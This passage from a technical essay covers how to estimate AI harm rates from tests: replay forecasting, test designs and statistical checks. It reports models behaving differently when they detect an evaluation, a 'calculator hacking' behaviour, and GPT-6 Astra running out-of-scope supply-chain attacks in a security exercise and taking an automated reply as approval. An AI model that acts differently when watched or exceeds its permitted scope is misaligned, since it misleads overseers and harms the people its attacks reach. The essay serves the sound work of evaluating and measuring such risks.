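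The typical error also doesn't show that the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts that were off by more than a factor of 1.5 were all too low. The worst was for calculator hacking, where the method predicted a sharp fall but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the method in its current form.

The method did better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. The researchers knew of no other new form of misalignment in this period, so the evidence that the method can discover new behaviours comes from one case.

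Some real use had no weight in these forecasts because the sample left out business accounts, programming tools, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. The weights also change over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers now think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

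The sample includes long conversations in their natural proportion, but the method tests them only in part, because the new model writes just one reply, following a history that the old model wrote. If the new model tends to steer conversations toward harm over 50 messages, the replay won't show it. This could have contributed to the forecast for emotional reliance being three times too low, but that is only a guess, because the published rates aren't broken down by conversation length. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

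Rare harms are out of reach too. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for conversations up to three years old. But WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may give worse estimates for other companies' products.

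### Why simulated tools are the weak point

A forecast can be wrong because it uses the wrong conversations or because the replay is unrealistic. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With the right model and the right conversations, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the replay or from chance. Unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

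They suspect that the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem, which they have since fixed: the replays ran through different software from ChatGPT. Tool use is a harder problem because when a model searches the web or edits a file, the result depends on the state of the world at that moment, which has changed by the time of the replay. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems would avoid this, but the model could then do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

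Their solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 as a programming agent. To check the realism, they gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and had it pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

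A judge's failure to spot a fake is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a correct harm rate. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and got misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. In that test, though, the model's actions mostly resembled those in the record. As the researchers point out, the record is less useful when a new model acts very differently. More of the simulator's output is then guesswork, so the simulator is probably least reliable when the new model does something that earlier models never did.

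### When being tested is itself a setting

Models can often detect when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed conversations. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

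If these clues change a model's behaviour, then being tested is an attribute like any other, except that it is present in nearly every test and absent from nearly all real use. In the additive regression, it would add a term c to the log-odds in every test:

log-odds in tests = b + c

log-odds in real use = b

Tests alone can't separate b from c, because c is present in every test. Suppose tests give a harm rate of 1%, and the signs of a test cut the odds of harm to a fifth of what they are in real use. The rate in real use is then 4.8%, but more tests would still give 1%.

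To measure c, a tester has to vary the signs that a prompt is a test while keeping the task the same. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this with 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless. They put one of three sentences in front of each request, describing it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. With two wordings of each request and seven samples of each prompt, this gave 840 answers per model. The judge didn't see the added sentence, so the sentence couldn't influence its judgments.

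The table shows how the rates changed, in percentage points, when the sentence mentioned an evaluation instead of live use.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3 7B | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |

OLMo gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time under the evaluation sentence and 7.1% under the live one, so a test that used the evaluation sentence would have found about half the live rate. Three of the other models gave harmful answers more often under the evaluation sentence, so the same test would have made them look more dangerous than they are. A correction worked out on one model could therefore push the estimate for another in the wrong direction. It might not even carry over to a later version of the same model, since OLMo also refused less under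 the evaluation sentence before its instruction and safety training.

This is a small pilot study, and its numbers could easily change. One request produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. When Burnat and Davidson used a second judge, OLMo's difference stayed in the same direction, but most of the contrast between OLMo and the other models was no longer statistically significant. The two judges disagreed about what counts as harmful. The second sometimes flagged refusals because they mentioned the dangerous subject, and the first counted general explanations as harmful when the second did not.

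The added sentences also only crudely imitate the difference between testing and real use. Real users don't tell the model they are live, so the standalone version may be closer to ordinary use. OLMo's rate on that version was 6.4%. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" mentions both safety and testing, and a model could be reacting to either.

### GPT-6 Astra without its filters

Testers sometimes change the system on purpose, so their results apply to a setting that most users never encounter. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. According to Help Net Security's news report on the test, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. In a supply-chain attack,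 an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. In a report on another of its cyber tests, AISI says that it removes such filters to find out what a model can really do, and that these conditions don't reflect how the public accesses models.

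So 29.2% is the harm rate at a setting that almost never occurs in public use. Estimating an overall rate also requires the share of real tasks that resemble the exercise and the share of attacks that the filters would miss, neither of which the test measured. If one task in 10,000 resembles the exercise and the filters miss 1% of attacks, the overall rate is about three in ten million. If the filters miss 10%, it is about three in a million. The 29.2% is much more relevant when someone obtains the model without its filters.

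Other features of the test could have raised or lowered the rate. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no, though many agents run with nobody watching. The institute's main worry was that Astra had noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. The institute also rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

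The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison between two models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by a security company, describes another simulation with 54,218 tasks. Monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models did the same tasks, Astra misbehaved less than half as often as Sol in this simulation. In AISI's exercise, it misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests counted different things, so both results could be right. Which model is safer overall depends on how much real use resembles each test. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

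A later test by the institute was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, no security staff responded, some Windows protections were disabled, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. But the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding them. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what would happen to a real company.

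The time a test allows is also a setting. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took more than 42.6 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have missed at least half of them.

### A limit that one curve meets and another misses

Suppose a company will release a model only if its overall harm rate is below 0.05%. It expects 60% of use to come from conversations of 10 messages, 30% from conversations of 20 and 10% from conversations of 60. Tests have measured harm rates of 0.02% at 10 messages and 0.04% at 20, and nobody has tested 60.

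The rate doubled between the two tested lengths. A rate proportional to length would fit both measurements exactly, and so would one that doubles with every ten messages.

| Curve | Rate at 60 messages | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to length | 0.12% | 0.036% |
| Doubling every ten messages | 0.64% | 0.088% |

The model meets the limit under only the first of the two curves. As with temperature, the fit to the tested settings can't show which curve is right beyond those settings. A company that fits only the first curve would report 0.036%, perhaps with a narrow interval around it, and release the model.

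Testing 1,000 conversations of 60 messages would probably settle the matter, since it would produce about one harmful result under the first curve and about six under the second. If the company has to decide without that test, the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the true rate is above the limit, L the cost of releasing a model that is above it, and D the cost of holding back a model that is below it. Releasing costs q · L on average and holding back costs (1 − q) · D, so releasing is the cheaper choice only if

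q < D/(D + L)

If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should release the model only if q, the chance that the true rate is above the limit, is below 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose the company is 80% confident in the first curve. The weighted average of the two overall rates is 0.046%, which meets the limit. But there is a 20% chance that the true rate is above the limit, more than twice the 9% allowed, so the company should hold the model back.

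The relative severity of the two mistakes varies from case to case. L is lower if the company can quickly withdraw or repair the model, and much higher if it publishes the weights, because it can't take them back. The harm after a release reveals an underestimate, but an overestimate that stops a release may never be discovered, because there is no real use to compare it with.

### What a safety margin costs

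Companies can guard against underestimates by multiplying every forecast by a safety margin before comparing it with the limit. The GPT-5.4 forecasts illustrate the drawback of doing this. Suppose the limit had been 30 cases per 100,000 replies for each of the 20 behaviours, although a real company would set a stricter limit for sexual content involving children than for claiming to have had real-world experiences. The actual rates were above that limit for ten behaviours and below it for the other ten.

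| Forecast multiplied by | Above the limit, but passed | Below the limit, but failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |

Without a margin, four behaviours would have passed when they should have failed. A fourfold margin catches three of them but also fails six behaviours that were within the limit. Each false alarm means delay, or extra safeguards that make the model less useful. If false alarms are frequent, people may also start to ignore the forecasts. OpenAI similarly says that the large errors in its own predictions make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real or an artefact of the method.

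Calculator hacking still passes with a fourfold margin. Catching it would have taken an eighteenfold margin, which would also have failed nine of the ten behaviours that were within the limit. A margin works well against errors of a familiar size, but this error came from a fault in the replay. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 itself, which was already in public use, and comparing the results with its real rates might have revealed the fault before GPT-5.4 was released.

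## How should test settings be chosen, and estimates for the rest checked?

The worst errors so far came from settings that nobody tested, so the choice of settings matters as much as the statistics. A tester can choose all the settings before seeing any results, or use each result to choose the next setting. Most settings stay untested either way, and the estimates for them need to be checked separately.

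### Running every combination, or a fraction

A *full factorial design* tests every combination of the chosen attributes, so the tester can estimate every interaction and has no combination left to predict. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) used one to test all eight combinations of three two-valued attributes: a single question or a longer conversation, an evidence-based or an alternative treatment, and a positive or negative framing. An and colleagues needed 32 combinations for their five attributes, and ten two-valued attributes would need 1,024.

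In a *fractional factorial design*, the tester runs a chosen part of the grid. Suppose the attributes are role-play, a long conversation, and Swahili instead of English. The tester runs each attribute alone and all three together, which is four of the eight combinations. Suppose also that role-play and a long conversation have no effect separately but together raise the harm rate from 1% to 20%, and that the language never matters.

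| Test | Harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Role-play only | 1% |
| Long conversation only | 1% |
| Swahili only | 1% |
| All three | 20% |

The two Swahili tests average 10.5% and the two English tests average 1%, so Swahili seems to add 9.5 percentage points. But in these four tests, the prompt is in Swahili exactly when role-play and the long conversation are both present or both absent, so no analysis of the four results can separate the effect of Swahili from the interaction between role-play and the long conversation. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. Adding up the three apparent effects gives a predicted rate of 10.5% for role-play in a long English conversation, about half the true 20%.

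Testing a larger fraction of the combinations leaves the effects aliased with less likely interactions. For the five attributes that An and colleagues varied, a well-chosen 16 of the 32 combinations would be enough to estimate a starting level, five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions, provided that no three attributes interact. Estimating these 16 numbers uses all 16 results, so none are left to check whether three attributes do interact.

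*TCARD* (2026) tests a much smaller fraction. It looks for instructions that help a model with maths problems, and each prompt contains three of 15 optional instructions. The experiment runs 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each prompt contains three pairs of instructions, so the 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs and leave at least 42 untested. This design is sensible for finding instructions that help on average, but it would be a poor way to look for two instructions that are harmful only when combined.

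### Covering every pair

Software testers have a design for exactly that problem. A *covering array* of strength two is a list of tests in which every pair of values, for every two attributes, appears at least once. Suppose a tester varies four attributes with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine tests are enough:

| Test | Language | Conversation | Role | Tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
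| 1 | English | short | none | none |
| 2 | English | medium | doctor | search |
| 3 | English | long | novelist | code |
| 4 | Swahili | short | doctor | code |
| 5 | Swahili | medium | novelist | none |
| 6 | Swahili | long | none | search |
| 7 | Hindi | short | novelist | search |
| 8 | Hindi | medium | none | code |
| 9 | Hindi | long | doctor | none |

There are six pairs of attributes with nine pairs of values each, and the table contains all 54 pairs of values. Nine combinations picked at random would contain about 36. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT. A covering array saves more tests when the grid is larger. For the twelve factors that Järviniemi and colleagues varied, it needs at least 64 tests, because some of the factors have eight values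 each, while the full grid has over seven million combinations.

The case for covering arrays assumes that no failure involves more than t attributes. If that holds, covering every combination of t values is as good as testing everything, according to *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019). In ordinary software, most failures involve only one or two attributes, but nobody has shown this for language models.

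If a failure needs three values together, the nine tests will probably miss it, because each test contains four triples of values and together they cover only 36 of the 108 possible. For example, a model that does harm only as a novelist in a long Swahili conversation would pass all nine tests.

The array doesn't reliably catch failures caused by pairs of settings either, because a language model's output is partly random. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that running each combination once may be too little for such systems. If Swahili with the code tool has a harm rate of 10%, the single output from test 4 has a 90% chance of being harmless. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, a tester would need 29 outputs per test, or 261 across the array.

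The array also doesn't give a harm rate for the other 72 combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier uses of these methods in deep learning aim at coverage and don't model how interactions affect behaviour. An additive regression would fit the nine results perfectly even if the attributes interacted strongly, because it has nine numbers to estimate (a starting level and two for each attribute).

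Some combinations are also impossible, such as a request to run a program when the model has no code tool. Wu and colleagues give a word-processor example in which three of nine tests switch on both superscript and subscript for the same character. Deleting those three tests would also remove the other pairs of settings they contain, so the tester has to exclude impossible combinations before generating the array.

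### Passing every test and failing in between

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (November 2026) measured how much such designs miss. They asked four small open models 1,500 questions about images. They degraded each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors, at four strengths each. They ran all 400 combinations of a degraded image with a degraded question, so they could check any smaller set of tests against the full results. The failures they counted were wrong answers or answers in the wrong format, not harmful ones.

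Each model's combined tests used only the questions it had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The two Qwen models got 29% and 26% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed only about 0.5% of the combined tests. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly ("Black") with a slight blur alone and with some slightly garbled letters alone, but answered "Brown" when the two were combined.

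Milder combinations can fail even when the most severe ones pass, although many testers would try the most severe first and expect the milder ones to be safer. Wan and Wang ran the strongest version of every pair of changes, 25 tests per question. Of the questions that also passed these, 14% and 11% failed at some milder combination. In their data, typing errors at strength 4 can fall on different letters from those at strength 3, so a higher strength isn't simply more of the same change. The same is probably true of "more severe" versions of a harmful request.

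The table shows what share of the vulnerable questions each way of choosing 25 combinations would have found.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did only slightly better than chance, because these failures depended on the exact kind and strength of both changes. Using other models' failures to choose tests worked best. This takes little extra work for a company that has already run the full grid on its older models, but building the records from scratch would have taken over 300,000 queries. The failures look real, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, while under 1% of matched tests that had passed failed on the rerun.

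### Letting results choose the next test

An adaptive design spends more tests where earlier results suggest trouble. Bayesian Safety Validation, the method that Moss and colleagues applied to the aircraft runway detector, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to pick the next three tests. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of failure at setting x, σ(x) the uncertainty of that prediction, and p(x) how common the setting is in real use. The three rules are:

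- *Explore.* Run the setting with the highest σ(x) · p(x)^(1/αt), where t is the number of the round and α is a constant. The exponent shrinks as t grows, so the search starts with common settings and later spreads to rare ones.
- *Refine the boundary.* Run the setting with the highest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · p(x)^(1/αt). The product f(1 − f) is largest at f = 0.5, the border between predicted failure and predicted success.
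- *Sample likely failures.* Pick a setting at random from those where f(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5, favouring the ones that are common in real use.

The method then refits the Gaussian process and repeats. The runway detector failed 571 of 999 tests, whereas it would have failed about six if the tests had been drawn from expected use. The estimated probability of failure in use was 0.58%, and this estimate had settled after just over 400 tests.

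The raw share of failed tests, 57%, is about a hundred times the estimated risk of 0.58% because the method deliberately looks for failures and then weights each setting by its use.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, but on three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1% of the truth. Moss and colleagues also tried each rule alone on one of these problems, with 90 tests each time. Boundary refinement was off by 94%, since it can settle on one region of failures and miss others. Exploration was off by 4.4%, close to the 3.6% for all three rules together, but only 4% of its tests were failures, compared with 30% for the three together. A tester who only wants the failure rate could therefore do well with exploration alone, but the other rules supply more failures to study and repair.

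### Adapting the method to language models

For a language model, the second and third rules should replace the 50% border with the highest harm rate that the company will accept. The 50% border works for the runway detector because it either finds the runway in a given image or doesn't. A chatbot with a harm rate of 2% at every setting would never reach 50%, so the version of the method for predictable systems would estimate its risk as zero.

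Moss and colleagues also have a version for systems with random outcomes. It reweights the actual test results by how likely each setting was to be picked, as importance sampling does. This works only if the tester picks settings at random with known probabilities, so the first two rules must be replaced with random draws that favour high scores. In a simulated navigation task with one varying number, this version found failures in about 9% of tests, compared with 0.041% for ordinary sampling.

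The number of attributes is a harder problem. The runway experiment varied only two numbers, whereas a language model's settings include roles, languages and wordings. The Gaussian process needs a measure of similarity between these settings, such as how similar a novelist is to a doctor. Fitting it also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, so with ten times as many tests, fitting takes a thousand times as long.

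The estimate also depends heavily on p(x), as Moss and colleagues stress. They assumed that approach angles cluster around three degrees, and they suggest learning the real distribution from flight records. A developer could use a chatbot's logs in the same way.

A proxy that is easier to run than the real system can reduce the number of real tests needed. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, used proxies such as simulators to decide where to test robots and driving software, and found up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of real tests. For a language model, the proxy could be a smaller model. Suppose a surrogate fitted to the large model's results predicts an average harm rate of 4% on a sample of role-play settings. The small model's harm rate is 10% on that sample but 20% on a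 much larger set of role-play settings, so the sample was probably milder than usual. The method adds a fraction β of this 10-point difference to the 4% estimate, where β depends on how strongly the two models' results are correlated. If β is 0.3, the estimate rises to 7%.

### Five outputs, then a decision

The same idea applies to choosing how many times to sample each prompt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled five outputs per prompt from two small models, using 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures. A separate run with 150 outputs per prompt found failures for 790 of these, or 16%. The overall failure rate hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five outputs per prompt were enough to estimate that rate but too few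 to identify many of the risky prompts.

A classifier trained on the five-output results to predict failure from a prompt's text and meaning then ranked the prompts that had shown no failures.

| Model | Clean prompts that later failed | Same, in the top-ranked tenth | Share of these failures found in that tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0% | 40.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 18.7% |

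For Qwen, sampling the top tenth of the clean prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 outputs and finds a quarter of the hidden failures. Sampling all the clean prompts that often takes about 738,000 outputs. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen.

The other three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were in prompts the classifier had ranked lower, and Broadwater and Broadwater say that a low score doesn't establish safety. The judge also agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 outputs, and the human considered about a fifth of the outputs it flagged to be fine. Each prompt had 150 outputs that could trigger a false alarm, so some of Qwen's 790 hidden failures may not be real.

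### Leaving out the right results

Testers usually check a statistical model by setting aside a random part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the part they set aside. A model can pass this check and still predict badly at untested settings. In the worked example of a threat and a goal, the regression predicted 18% for the untested combination, but the true rate was 46%. If the tester sets aside a random tenth of the outputs, they come from the same three tested combinations as the rest, so the regression predicts them almost perfectly.

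Cody and colleagues trained a neural network to read upright handwritten digits. It got 99% of a held-out sample of upright digits right, but 44% of digits rotated by 45 degrees. They also described each image by four simple features, such as how dark it was, and checked whether every pair of the image's feature values had appeared in the training data. Among the rotated images, the network got 49% right when every pair had appeared and 18% right when at least one hadn't.

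To check predictions for new combinations, the tester should therefore remove every output from one combination, refit the regression, predict that combination's rate, and repeat for the others. This isn't possible in the worked example, because the regression needs all three combinations to estimate its three numbers. That is a good reason to test more combinations than the equation requires. To check predictions for a new kind of request, the tester should leave out all the wordings of a request together. Broadwater and Broadwater did this by keeping prompts with the same intent in the same part of the split, though they note that this doesn't show the ranking would work in a new domain.

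For a numerical setting, the tester should leave the outermost tested value out of the fit and check how well the curve predicts it. Suppose the harm rate is 1% in conversations of 10 messages, 2% at 20 and 8% at 40, and the tester wants the rate at 60. A curve proportional to length and a curve that doubles every ten messages both fit the first two rates, but the first predicts 4% at 40 and the second predicts 8%. The measured 8% clearly favours the second curve, which predicts 32% at 60, compared with 6% for the first. Leaving out the middle value would have been a weaker test, because the curve would have had measurements on both sides of it.

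The check tests the curve only 20 messages beyond the data, the same distance as from 40 to 60. It provides little evidence about 200 messages, where the doubling curve would give a harm rate far above 100%.

### Distance, rival curves and direct tests

A hold-out check gives the typical error at settings like those left out. Meyer and Pebesma, who work on statistical models for maps, asked how far from the data that error still applies. In *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), they define a *dissimilarity index*:

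DI = distance to the nearest measured point / average distance between measured points

The distance gives more weight to variables that matter more for the prediction. The *area of applicability* is the region where the index is below a threshold, and the hold-out error should apply there on average. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for such checks, gives the threshold as the 75th percentile of the index among the measured points plus 1.5 times the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

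Applying this method to temperature in the Challenger data, with each flight compared with the others, gives a threshold of about 0.3. The planned launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight and had an index of about 2.8, so the method would have marked the prediction as unsupported without any information about O-rings.

One close measured point is enough to put a new point inside the area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts how many measured points lie within the threshold. Any weakness in the hold-out check also affects the area. If random hold-outs underestimated the error, the tester would apply that underestimate to the whole area.

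The tester should also fit several equations that pass the hold-out checks and report the range of their predictions, as in the temperature example. Even close agreement doesn't prove the predictions are right, because the equations may all miss the same peak.

The most convincing check is to run the settings with the highest predicted rates. Chance will have pushed some of these predictions up, and a fresh sample corrects that. But this check finds only overestimates, and underestimates are more dangerous, so the tester should also run a random sample of the settings with low predicted rates. If all 59 settings in such a sample are below the limit, then with 95% confidence at most about 5% of the low-rated settings are above it. Showing that each of the 59 has a harm rate below 1% takes about 300 harmless outputs per setting, or 17,700 in total. Even then, the tester won't know which of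 the untested low-rated settings, if any, are above the limit, or how high their harm rates are.

### A proof for one prompt

All these checks are statistical. The July 2026 paper *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* provides something closer to proof, but only for a single prompt and in one direction.

A language model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The model gives the probability of each branch, and multiplying these along a path gives the exact probability of that answer. Suppose the model starts with "Sure" 0.1% of the time and then writes a harmful sentence with probability 20%. That path has a probability of 0.02%, so the harm rate is at least that high. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful paths found so far gives a lower bound that can only rise as the search continues. The method assumes that once an answer becomes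 harmful, it stays harmful however it continues.

The search first explores probable branches where the model's activations resemble those of harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide to harm, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound still holds.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers within a budget of 1,000 tokens. At temperature 0.8, the exact binomial interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from zero to 4.9%. A tree search raised the lower end to about six in ten million. This proves that the harm is possible, which sampling had not shown, but the upper end is still about 80,000 times the lower. Because the upper end comes from sampling, the tree search can't show that a model is safe, although it can show that one is unsafe.

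Each experiment took about an hour on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and covered one prompt at several temperatures. At that pace, the 520 prompts in AdvBench would take about three weeks. The proof is also only as reliable as the judge. In this experiment, the judge checked for certain words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful.

The bound doesn't carry over to other prompts because changing the prompt changes the probability of every branch. Extending it to another prompt requires assuming a limit on that change. Suppose each changed word can shift the log-odds of harm by at most 2. For a prompt that differs by three words, the lower bound then falls from six in ten million to about 1.5 in a billion, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 95%. Nobody has established such a limit, and even harmless rewording can change the harm rate by orders of magnitude,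 so the true figure may well exceed 2. The paper leaves extending the method to many prompts to future work.

### What to report with each estimate

Readers can judge an estimated rate only if the report also gives the evidence and assumptions behind it. The table shows how a report could present these for the combination of a threat and a goal. Some details are made up because the worked example doesn't include them.

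| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Setting | Threat and goal both present, English, temperature 1, one attempt |
| Type of estimate | Extrapolation, with no outputs from this combination |
| Evidence | 1,000 outputs each with neither (1% harmful), the threat alone (4%) and the goal alone (5%) |
| Choice of tests | Fixed before the first result |
| Estimate | 18%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 32% if the effects add on the log-odds scale |
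| Other assumptions | 8% if the rates add, 46% if the two attributes interact and multiply the odds by another four |
| Hold-out check | Impossible with three combinations |
| Judge | Catches 90% of harmful outputs and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, not corrected for |
| Share of real use | Unknown |
| Most useful next test | 30 outputs at this combination |

The description of the setting has to include options that the tester did not change. Broadwater and Broadwater report the temperature and the maximum length, but they left top-p and top-k at the provider's defaults and have no record of the exact model revision. If the provider changes the defaults or the model, a later tester could get a different rate and be unable to tell why.

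A tester who tuned the scenario until the system misbehaved, or let an algorithm search for failures, can't treat the results as a random sample. If earlier results influenced which tests were run next, the row on the choice of tests should give the rule for picking them and any weights used to correct for it.

Without the row on other assumptions, a reader would reasonably take 32% as a cautious upper limit.
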